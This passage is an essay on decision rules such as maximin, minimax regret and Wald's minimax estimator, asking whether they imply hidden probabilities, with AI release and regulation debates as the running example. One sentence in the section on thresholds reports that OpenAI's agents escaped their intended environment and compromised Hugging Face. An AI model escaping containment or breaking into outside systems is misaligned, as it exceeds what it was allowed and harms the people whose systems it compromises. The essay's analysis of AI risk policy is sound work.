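# Do maximin, minimax-regret and robust decision rules avoid implicit probabilities?

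## What the rules are, and when a choice implies a probability

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result of an action depends on facts the chooser does not know. In its standard method, the chooser assigns a probability to each way the world might be, weights each option's possible results by those probabilities, and takes the option with the best weighted average. Statisticians, economists and engineers have also developed rules that require no probabilities, or only a range of them. The best known, maximin, picks the option whose worst possible result is best. Supporters recommend such rules where there is little evidence, as in climate policy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Theorists disagree about whether the rules avoid probabilities or use them implicitly.

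The argument over stated odds for AI reached the general public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) also reports two older estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". People who give such figures do not always trust them. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Hinton calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

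Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such probabilities at all. They argue that the estimates are guesswork, because no past event resembles human extinction from AI closely enough to supply a frequency and no theory predicts it. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median "superforecaster" (a forecaster with a strong record on other questions) gave 0.38%. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

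A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty cuts both ways, since someone who cannot say how large the risk is cannot be confident that restrictions are a mistake either. Critics can add that a government that declines to state odds must still either allow a release or stop it, and each choice makes sense only at some odds. On this view, every choice reveals a probability, and refusing to state it only shields it from scrutiny. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simpler reason for stating the numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that even a lightly held opinion is clearest as a percentage, because a word like "unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%.

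Others hold that a government can choose well without settling on any one set of odds. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends rules for planners who do not find it credible to put a probability distribution on what they do not know. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed a method for long-term policy in the same spirit. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), who have some sympathy for that method, ask in *Tough enough?* whether its appeal depends on an implicit probability measure of the kind its users say they lack. They think this objection may have an answer for some versions of the method but is harder to evade for others.

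### The parts of a decision

An *option* is something the chooser can do, and the *menu* is the list of options. A *state* is one way the world might be, described in enough detail to determine each option's result. *Utility* is a number that measures how good a result is by the chooser's own standards. Manski, who writes about governments, calls it welfare.

An AI company, for example, might have to decide whether to release a new model or hold it back. In one of the two possible states the model is safe, and in the other it would cause a catastrophe if released.

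| | The model is safe | The model causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −990 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are hypothetical and describe a release that does some good if all goes well and a great deal of harm otherwise.

A *prior* is a single assignment of probabilities to the states. With two states, it is set by one number, *p*, the probability of catastrophe if the company releases the model. This is narrower than the figures in the newspapers. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that a policymaker needs to know how much a particular measure changes the risk, which can't be read from a general estimate of doom from AI.

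An option's *expected utility* is the average of its utilities across the states, each weighted by its probability. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky (2021) gives the example of a purchase with a 1% chance of bringing in a $500 airfare refund. It is worth $5 on average, so he should not pay $10 for it. Few people do this calculation for most of their decisions. Karnofsky treats it as an ideal that some people want to follow explicitly where they can and use as a rough guide elsewhere.

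A *set of priors* is a collection of probability assignments that the chooser uses instead of a single one, such as every value of *p* from 0.1% to 5%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives an example that shows why someone might want a whole set. A person has seen three of a die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. Any number of the three hidden faces may have stars, so the chance of rolling a star may be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. The person could reason from the visible faces and say 1/3, or could keep the whole range if they see no reason to assume the hidden faces are like the visible ones. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility, and thinks that uncertainty about AI is mostly like not knowing the hidden faces and only a little like not knowing how the die will land. He also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper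 limits on a probability, because combining the views of experts who contradict each other can make that interpretation invalid.

Economists and philosophers use the term *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, when the evidence does not single out one prior. Policy analysts speak of *deep uncertainty* when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models, probabilities or values. Giving each possibility equal probability, as the principle of indifference recommends, does not solve the problem, because the answer depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection holds. Grossi argues that indifference gives a higher chance of doom in this model than one might first suppose, because of how the layers relate to each other.

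### The rules

Five rules, or families of rules, account for most of the proposals.

- Maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is best.
- Maxmin expected utility, also called Gamma-maximin: choose the option whose lowest expected utility over a set of priors is highest.
- Minimax regret: choose the option whose largest regret over all states is smallest, where *regret* is the gap, in a given state, between an option's result and the best result on the menu.
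- Robust decision making: simulate a large number of possible futures and look for a strategy that performs acceptably in a wide range of them.
- Info-gap analysis: decide what result would be good enough, and choose the option that still achieves it when the best estimate is wrong by the widest margin.

Robust decision making, the RAND method, is the least prescriptive of the five. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Lempert and colleagues as writing that it "does not determine the best strategy" and instead shows decision-makers the main trade-offs. But the same researchers recommend robustness and a good-enough standard as criteria for choosing, so the method belongs with the other four.

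A company that follows maximin holds the model back, since the worst result of releasing is −990 and the worst result of holding is 0. A company that follows minimax regret also holds it back, because holding a safe model forgoes only 10, while releasing a dangerous one is 990 worse than holding it. As Manski stresses, the two rules coincide only in special cases. They would differ here if the result of releasing a dangerous model were −5 instead of −990. The maximin company would still hold, because 0 is better than −5, but the minimax-regret company would release, because its largest regret would be 5 from releasing and 10 from holding.

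Neither company used *p*, but both needed someone to include catastrophe in the list of states. If it were left out as too far-fetched, both would release the model. Manski accepts that the list is subjective, but asks that it "embody some reasonable sense of credibility" and be supported by theory and data. So someone must judge what could credibly happen before applying any rule, even one that uses no probabilities.

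### The 1% threshold

Now suppose the company maximises expected utility. Releasing is worth 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −990 with probability *p*:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 990 × *p* = 10 − 1000*p*

Holding is worth 0 whatever *p* is. Releasing is worth 10 − 1000*p*, so it is better only if *p* is below 10/1000, or 1%. Holding is better above 1%, and the two tie at exactly 1%.

The *implied interval* of a choice is the range of probabilities under which the chosen option has the highest expected value in its menu. On these utilities, the implied interval for the probability of catastrophe is 1% to 100% for holding and 0 to 1% for releasing. Holding narrows down the probability very little, since a company that thinks catastrophe barely more likely than 1% and one that thinks it nearly certain would both hold. Releasing is far more informative, because it fits only a company that puts the probability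 at 1% or less.

Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The tournament's figures are not probabilities for this one release, but if they were, the median superforecaster's 0.38% would favour releasing and the median AI expert's 3% would favour holding. Harford mentions a newer project whose forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, which would be compatible with either choice.

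A forecaster's track record wouldn't help much near the threshold either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they predict. One always reports it exactly, and the other does too, except that it never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better on a standard logarithmic rule. But the difference matters to the company, because the second forecaster can never report a probability low enough to make releasing the better option.

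An implied interval can also be empty. Suppose the company can also run a small trial, worth +0.05 if the model is safe and −8 if it is not. The trial's expected utility is 0.05 − 8.05*p*, which beats holding only when *p* is below about 0.6%. At any such probability a full release is worth more than 3.7, so the trial is not the best option under any prior. But its largest regret is 9.95, against 10 for holding and 990 for releasing. A company that follows minimax regret and has to pick one of the three outright therefore runs the trial, and its choice does not imply any probability.

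### The threshold moves with the utilities

The 1% threshold comes from the payoffs. When holding is worth 0, the threshold is the gain from a safe release divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a catastrophe, here 10/(10 + 990). Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged, but changing the ratio of the gain to the loss changes it.

| Change to the example | Releasing is better only if *p* is below |
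|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Catastrophe is worth −90 | 10% |
| Catastrophe is worth −9,990 | 0.1% |
| A safe release is worth +100 | about 9.2% |
| Holding is worth −5 in both states | 1.5% |
| Catastrophe is worth −10 billion | about one in a billion |

The row with holding at −5 could describe a company that loses ground to a competitor while it waits. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people, like the chooser in the last row, give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent every later human life. For them, holding implies only that *p* is at least about one in a billion, which few people would deny.

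An analyst can't infer a probability from a single choice without separate information about the decision-maker's utilities, because a cautious choice may reflect either a high probability of catastrophe or a strong aversion to the loss. Governments that share a prior can choose differently because they weigh the loss differently, and the same choice can come from very different priors. A critic who tells a government that its caution implies odds of at least 1% is therefore assuming something about how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be.

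### Three claims

Even when the utilities are agreed, the remark that a decision implies a probability can mean any of the following:

- some prior fits this one choice;
- one prior fits all of the person's choices;
- the person believes that prior.

People slide easily between them, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that some prior fits a single choice is usually weak. With two options, it is true unless the rejected option is better in every state, because putting all the probability on a state where the chosen option does at least as well makes that option optimal. The claim is informative when the implied interval of probabilities is narrow, or when, as with the small trial, the interval is empty and the claim is therefore false.

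It is much harder to find a single prior that fits all of a person's choices. Suppose the company has held the model back and is then offered, for 0.5, a contract that pays 100 if later tests show that the model would have caused a catastrophe. The contract's expected gain is 100*p* − 0.5, so buying it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.5%. The company refuses. Holding the model back fits any probability from 1% upward, and refusing the contract fits any probability up to 0.5%, so no single probability fits both choices.

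The company has not necessarily made a mistake. It may be following maxmin expected utility with the set of priors from 0.1% to 5%. Releasing looks worst at 5%, where its expected utility is −40, so the company holds. The contract looks worst at 0.1%, where its expected utility is −0.4, so the company refuses. An option's *worst-case prior* is the prior in the set that gives it the lowest expected utility, and here it differs between the two offers. No single prior fits both choices, though each is consistent with some prior. Much of the debate between the rule's supporters and critics is about whether this is a defect or a sensible response to poor evidence.

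In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage listed consistency conditions on a person's preferences and proved that they hold exactly when the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under one prior and one utility function. Anyone who accepts the conditions therefore has a strong reason to choose this way. But the theorem doesn't imply a prior for someone whose choices violate them, such as the company with the contract.

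Savage's theorem does not show that a planner believes the probabilities her choices imply. Manski distinguishes two views of the probabilities in expected utility. In the first, a planner starts with a probability distribution that expresses her uncertainty and uses it to choose. In the second, which is Savage's, the distribution is a mathematical construct that an observer derives from a pattern of hypothetical choices. An official might think the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% and still hold the model back because a statute requires her to guard against the worst case. With the utilities of the example, her choice implies a probability of at least 1%, which is at least five times what she believes. Another official might follow the same statute and have no opinion about the odds. Both would make the same decision, so an observer would need to question them, offer them bets or read a record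 of their reasoning to tell them apart.

A stated probability also doesn't convey everything a person thinks about the evidence. Lohn describes two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. One is 25% certain that it will happen, 75% certain that it will not, and claims no ignorance. The other has almost no evidence in either direction, 0.1% for and 0.3% against, and gets 25% from that 1-to-3 ratio. If they advised the company by expected utility, both would tell it to hold. Alexander sees nothing wrong with using the same number in both cases, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

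Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most people meet expert probabilities in rain forecasts and surgery odds, which come from a known procedure, and assume that a researcher's 20% chance of AI killing everyone does too. An implied probability is even easier to misread, because it may not be anyone's estimate. The "1% or more" inferred from a decision to hold may come only from arithmetic on utilities that an observer supplied.

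## The maximin argument for regulating AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities is political as well as statistical. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials restricted open releases of AI models, the companies and users who lost out could fairly ask how the probability of extinction was estimated. Officials could justify an estimate for asteroid strikes, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but for extinction from AI they could point only to forecasters' judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and few participants changed their minds, although the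 organisers offered money for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about combining an unreliable probability estimate with an enormous loss. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk could justify stopping AI development altogether, so it matters a great deal whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. They think nobody can tell which it is, and they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

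Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that regulators have never waited for precise odds. He points to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, where governments acted on risks they could only estimate or guess at. He recommends maximin when a technology creates "a nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm", and calls AI a prime example. He supported SB 1047, a California bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction.

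Tokson also thinks that people can estimate the odds. They can split extinction into three steps with partial precedents: AI becomes more capable than humans in general, its goals conflict with ours, and the more capable species displaces the less capable one. Multiplying hypothetical probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% for these steps gives an estimate of 1%. But if each figure could be half or twice as large, the result could be anything from about 0.1% to 8%. The company in the release example couldn't decide from that range, because its threshold is 1%, but it could use maximin to decide without any estimate.

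### What plain maximin implies

The maximin company's decision to hold is, by itself, consistent with any probability of catastrophe of 1% or more. But the company would also hold if a safe release were worth far more than 10, because it compares only the worst outcomes, −990 and 0.

| Gain from a safe release | Holding has the higher expected utility only if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 990 | 50% |
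| 8,910 | 90% |
| 98,010 | 99% |

For a gain of *G*, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + 990). This fraction approaches 1 as *G* grows but never reaches it, so for any probability below 1, a large enough gain makes releasing better. Therefore, the only probability of catastrophe that fits all of the company's choices is 1. Shrinking the loss has the same effect. If a dangerous release lost only 0.1 and a safe one still gained 10, the company would hold under maximin, but expected utility would favour holding only if *p* were above 99%.

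The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in 1975 to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that required a flight. The plane might crash, so under maximin the New Yorker must take the dull job. Harsanyi added that this reasoning amounts to giving the worst outcome a probability of one, or nearly one.

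Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives a regulatory version. A new heart drug has passed its trials and will probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term harm to millions of people. A regulator who follows maximin must reject the drug. Since no trial can rule out every such harm, she would have to reject almost every other new drug too.

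She need not believe that the harm is certain. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. A person who has no sharp probabilities may decide pessimistically, as if the probabilities were unfavourable, or a person may simply want to give worse outcomes more weight. In either case, the probability of 1 is the weight she gives the worst outcome, not her forecast.

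The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended maximin in 2024 against the similar charge that it assumes infinite aversion to risk. He replies that the charge presupposes odds that the regulator, in the case he is considering, does not have. He accepts that an observer could calculate probabilities from a regulator's choices, but says an observer could also do this from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers. The calculation doesn't show that the dogs or the regulator had good evidence about the odds. This is a fair answer to the claim that the regulator secretly holds a probability, but it doesn't justify her rejecting the heart drug, for which the experts did have an estimate.

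### When maximin is reasonable

Rawls did not recommend maximin for every decision. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was best when three conditions held together:

- the chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them;
- the chooser cares very little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

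In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for environmental policy. He added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so that nobody has to guard against every imaginable disaster.

The second and third conditions explain why a chooser might not need probabilities. When the possible gain is small and the possible loss is huge, the threshold probability is very low, like the one-in-a-billion threshold for a catastrophe worth −10 billion. Maximin and expected utility then lead to the same choice for almost any prior, so Harsanyi's objection has little force.

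Sunstein thinks Rawls's second condition makes maximin too easy to defend. Nobody objects to paying $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, but the precautions that governments argue about are expensive. He proposes asking instead how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the regulator would give up by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with no way to assign probabilities. A government following maximin would ban it. Sunstein would consider allowing it, because the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain.

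Sunstein presents this as a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. But the same figures imply that a ban has the higher expected value only if the chance of the loss is above 2,000/2,010, or about 99.5%. Anyone who finds his verdict obvious may be assuming that the loss is less likely than that.

Sunstein also argues that a society that applies maximin to a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown odds, spending heavily to remove each one, may have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He favours maximin when the worst case is far worse under one option, the gains are similar and caution does not require extreme sacrifices. He thinks strong precautions can be reasonable for AI where waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

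### Likelihood in the four conditions

Rawls's first condition concerns the quality of the evidence, so it does not require anyone to think catastrophe likely or unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best support for the claim that AI meets this condition, since their reasons for distrusting the estimates are also reasons for using a rule that doesn't need them. Tokson weakens his own argument, because if officials can multiply three rough estimates and trust the result, they are not in the situation for which Rawls designed the rule. Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range such as "above 1% but below 5%". Maxmin expected utility uses such a range, but plain maximin does not.

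The second condition is hard to meet for AI as a whole. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also forgo extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. An official who calls these gains small must think either that cures and prosperity would be worth little, which is implausible, or that AI is unlikely to deliver them, which is a judgment of likelihood. The condition is easier to meet for a six-month delay to one model, because most of the benefits would still come later. But a government that reasons this way about every model could delay them all, and the combined loss might be large.

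Rawls's third condition seems to depend on probability as well as on a value judgment about how bad an outcome is. He describes the rejected options as involving "grave risks", and a risk is grave partly because of its probability. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* takes him to mean that people reject options with "some probability, however minute" of a worse result. On that reading, the condition covers almost everything, because even driving to work carries a minute probability of death, so it needs Gardiner's requirement to limit it.

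Gardiner's requirement is explicitly about likelihood. He thought that both genetically modified crops and climate change met the conditions for precaution. Sunstein remarks that the crop example now looks badly out of date. An ecological disaster caused by modified crops would be as bad now as in 2006, but people now think it is less likely.

### Tokson's "nontrivial" risk

Tokson sets a similar limit by applying his version of the rule only to "nontrivial" risks. To show that AI qualifies, he cites a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or its functional equivalent at 10% or higher. His description fits one question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). In late 2023, Grace and her colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and gave different groups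 differently worded questions.

| Question: what is the probability of... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| the same result, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the result within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

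Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The median reached 10% only for the question about control, so the majority Tokson cites is slim and appears only with that wording. A fourth question asked how good or bad advanced AI would be overall, and 38% gave a probability of at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

The majority came from the wording about extinction through loss of control of AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

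A weaker version of Tokson's claim holds up better, since a majority gave at least 5% on all four questions, a level that Grace and colleagues call "nontrivial". Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the results partly because those who did not reply may have had different views. In the version published in 2025, Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, which reduces that worry but can't remove it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most, and suggests that existential risk was not their main concern. That is compatible with a 5% estimate, since a person can worry more about harms that are more likely.

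If the survey's median of 5% applied to a single release, maximin would be unnecessary in the original example, because a company that maximised expected utility would also hold. If a safe release were instead worth 100, releasing would have an expected utility of 45.5 at the same 5%, and only the maximin company would hold. Tokson sensibly accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms, but a policymaker who makes this comparison is no longer looking only at the worst case.

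### When every option can end in disaster

Permanently withholding a model removes the danger of releasing it, but most regulation does not remove that danger entirely. A developer could meet every requirement of a law like SB 1047 and still release a model that causes a catastrophe. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics: every available policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome, so a policymaker cannot use maximin to choose among them.

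It can even favour doing nothing. Suppose that safety rules cost 1 whatever happens and cut the probability of catastrophe from 0.8% to 0.4%.

| | Safe | Catastrophe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safety rules | +10 | −990 | 2 |
| Release with safety rules | +9 | −991 | 5 |

The safety rules raise expected utility from 2 to 5, but a government that follows maximin rejects them because the worst outcome is −991 with them and −990 without them. Tokson writes that regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk". Halving the probability of a catastrophe does reduce the risk, but plain maximin does not take that into account. A defender of the argument could ignore the cost of the rules in a catastrophe, when nobody would care about it, and break the resulting tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes. This would favor the safety rules if the list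 of possible states included one in which they catch a dangerous fault, but someone would have to judge that state realistic.

Regulation may also cause a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that restricting AI development would increase existential risk. The Trump administration regards slowing down as a threat in itself because it expects China to carry on, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Phillips-Robins notes that AI might design cures for humanity's worst diseases or might destroy humanity, and argues that a precautionary rule can't determine whether building it is riskier than not building it.

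Adding a third state to the release example shows how this affects maximin. In that state, a careless rival takes over the field if the company holds, so holding is worth −1,200, while releasing is still worth 10. The worst outcome of holding is now worse than the −990 from a dangerous release, so a company that follows maximin releases. If an analyst had entered −900 for the rival's victory, the company would have held.

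The two sides are arguing about the probability of the third state, but that probability makes no difference to this company. If it is *q*, and the chance of a catastrophe from releasing is 3%, releasing has an expected utility of −20 and holding has an expected utility of −1,200*q*, so releasing is better only if *q* is above about 1.7%. The maximin company would release even if *q* were one in a million. It could avoid this by excluding the rival's victory as unrealistic, but it would have to apply the same standard to the catastrophe from its own model.

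American security experts weighed the two dangers more directly in a 2026 survey. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most respondents see the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Maximin was supposed to make this kind of comparison unnecessary.

### A threshold without a number

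Defenders of maximin can admit that someone must decide which disasters are realistic but deny that this requires a numerical probability. People often make such judgments without one. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, observe that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, and they give no odds. An official could ask whether a disaster has a known mechanism, whether parts of it have already happened, and whether informed people still take it seriously after examining it. Some loss of control over AI passes this test. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Extinction is much further from anything that has happened, so the official would have to assess the steps from loss of control to extinction separately.

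Legislators also use words of this kind. The version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed in 2024, and the governor vetoed, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Applying this phrase requires a judgment about likelihood, but the phrase does not state a probability.

Phillips-Robins doubts that words are enough to set the cut-off, because the right level depends on the hazard. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not be. He argues that setting each cut-off correctly takes numerical probabilities, and that a regulator who has them might as well use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

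He is right about close cases, but many cases are not close. Suppose an official counts a danger as "realistic" only if its probability is at least about 0.1%. If the loss from a dangerous release is at least 999 times the gain from a safe one, holding is better at every probability she counts as realistic, and she needs no further estimate. In the original example the loss is only 99 times the gain, so the threshold is 1%. A probability between 0.1% and 1% would then count as realistic but still favour releasing, so judging the danger realistic would not be enough to justify holding.

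Her judgment sets a minimum for the probability of catastrophe but no exact value. That is less than a prior, and if the loss is large enough, she does not need exact odds. But it is still a judgment about likelihood, and a critic can reasonably ask how she knows that the catastrophe is not a one-in-a-million event.

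## A statistician estimating a proportion: Wald's minimax rule and the prior it matches

Officials who worry about extinction have almost no data on how likely it is. Statisticians usually have data, and from 1939 onward the mathematician Abraham Wald developed a version of the worst-case rule for them. For some of their problems, we can work out exactly which prior the rule matches.

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate θ, the proportion of a large batch of seeds that will germinate. She plants *n* of them and *X* sprout. She needs an *estimator*, a formula that turns *X* into an estimate of θ. Her loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and θ, so an error of 10 percentage points gives four times the loss of an error of 5. For any given θ, she can calculate the probability of each value of *X*, and so the estimator's average loss, called its *risk*. But she has no probabilities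 for θ. Under Wald's minimax rule, she chooses the estimator with the smallest maximum risk over all values of θ. This is maximin with losses in place of gains, and the only probabilities it uses are those of *X* given θ.

The obvious estimator is *X*/*n*, the proportion that sprouted. Its risk is θ(1 − θ)/*n*, which is largest when θ is one half. The minimax estimator is

(*X* + √*n*/2) / (*n* + √*n*)

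For 100 seeds, this is (*X* + 5)/110. If 60 sprout, she estimates 59.1%, and if 90 sprout, she estimates 86.4%. The formula pulls every estimate towards one half, where the obvious estimator, *X*/*n*, has its largest error. The formula's typical error (the square root of its risk) is about 4.5 percentage points whatever θ is. The typical error of *X*/*n* is 5 points if half the seeds are good, but only 3 points if 90% are. So she accepts a larger error for very good and very bad batches to get a smaller one for batches in the middle.

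### The matching prior

A statistician who was willing to use a prior might choose a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. When they are equal, the curve is symmetric around one half, and it gets narrower as they grow. With squared-error loss, the best estimate is the average value of θ given the data. For a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior this is

(*X* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*)

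The prior has the same effect as adding *a* sprouted seeds and *b* failed ones to the sample. When *a* and *b* both equal √*n*/2, the formula becomes the minimax estimator. The statistician who refused to give probabilities for θ therefore reports the same estimates as one who started from Beta(√*n*/2, √*n*/2).

Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derives these values by looking for a Bayes estimator (the best response to a prior) whose risk is the same for every θ. The risk of the estimator above is its variance plus the square of its bias:

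[*n*θ(1 − θ) + (*a* − (*a* + *b*)θ)²] / (*n* + *a* + *b*)²

In the expanded numerator, the coefficient of θ² is (*a* + *b*)² − *n* and the coefficient of θ is *n* − 2*a*(*a* + *b*). The risk is constant only if both are zero, which requires *a* = *b* = √*n*/2. The risk is then 1/[4(1 + √*n*)²].

So no estimator has a smaller maximum risk than the Bayes estimator. Any estimator's maximum risk is at least as large as its average risk under the Beta prior, and the Bayes estimator has the smallest such average. Because the Bayes estimator's risk is constant, its average risk equals its maximum risk.

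The Beta prior is also a *least favourable prior*, meaning that no other prior leaves the statistician with a higher risk when she uses the best estimator for it. The minimax estimator has the same risk under every prior, so her best estimator under any other prior does at least that well. Hoff compares the problem to a game in which an adversary picks the prior to maximise her loss and she picks the estimator to minimise it.

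### Why the prior is not a belief about the seeds

The matching prior depends on how many seeds she plans to plant.

| | 100 seeds | 10,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax estimate | (*X* + 5)/110 | (*X* + 50)/10,100 |
| Matching prior | Beta(5, 5) | Beta(50, 50) |
| Range holding about 95% of the prior's weight | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Prior probability that θ is outside 0.4 to 0.6 | about 53% | about 4% |
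| Minimax has lower risk than *X*/*n* if θ is between | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.43 and 0.57 |

If these priors were her beliefs, then before planting anything she would think it slightly more likely than not that θ was outside 0.4 to 0.6. After getting funds for a bigger experiment, she would think this very unlikely, even though the seeds are the same and she has learned nothing about them.

The prior that matches the minimax rule changes with the sample size even if a sponsor sets that size by tossing a coin, in which case the size carries no information about the proportion. A sample size may carry information when a statistician expects a proportion near one half and plans a larger sample because such proportions are the hardest to estimate, but then her belief determines the sample size.

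The same problem appears if she looks at the data early. Suppose that 70 of the first 100 seeds sprout. If she had planned to stop there, her minimax estimate would be 75/110, or 68%. If she had planned to test 10,000 and really believed the matching prior, her estimate would be 120/200, or 60%. A belief about the seeds should lead to the same estimate from the same 100 results, whatever she intended to do next.

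The prior tightens as *n* grows because the rule minimizes the worst-case risk. If the prior were fixed, a large sample would outweigh it, and the estimator would become almost the same as *X*/*n*, whose risk is highest when the true proportion is one half. To keep the risk equal at every proportion, the prior has to strengthen with *n*, though more slowly than the data. It counts for as much as 10 extra seeds in a sample of 100, and as much as 100 extra seeds in a sample of 10,000.

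Hoff gives two further results that make it hard to read the prior as a belief. One is that the estimates depend only on the prior's first *n* + 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on), so many different priors give the same estimator. In an experiment with a single seed, the minimax estimate is 3/4 if the seed sprouts and 1/4 if it doesn't. This matches Beta(1/2, 1/2), which is highest near 0 and 1. It also matches a prior that gives θ a 50% chance of being about 0.146 and a 50% chance of being about 0.854. These would be very different opinions about seeds, but nobody could tell from the estimates which one a statistician held.

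The matching prior also changes when the statistician changes only her loss function. If she divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors count more for very good or very bad batches, *X*/*n* becomes the minimax estimator. Its matching prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats all proportions as equally likely.

Statisticians have often treated such priors as tools for calculation. In *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, Hodges and Lehmann describe Wald's "Bayes method for obtaining minimax estimates", which they consider completely satisfactory whenever a prior with the right Bayes solution exists. A statistician who follows this method uses the prior to find the estimator and need not believe the prior.

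### The complete class theorem

The match between the seed estimator and a prior is an instance of Wald's *complete class theorem* of 1947. A rule is *admissible*, or undominated, if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the version Rougier (2015) gives in *Statistical Decision Theory*, for finitely many actions and states, a rule is admissible exactly when it has the lowest expected loss under some prior that gives every state a positive probability. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) treated this finite case earlier, in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*.

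The example of the company with the new AI model has only two states, so the proof is easy to draw. Losses are utilities with the sign reversed.

| | Loss if the model is safe | Loss if it causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | −10 | 990 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Small trial | −0.05 | 8 |

1. Plot each option as a point, with its loss in the safe state on the horizontal axis and its loss in the catastrophe state on the vertical axis.
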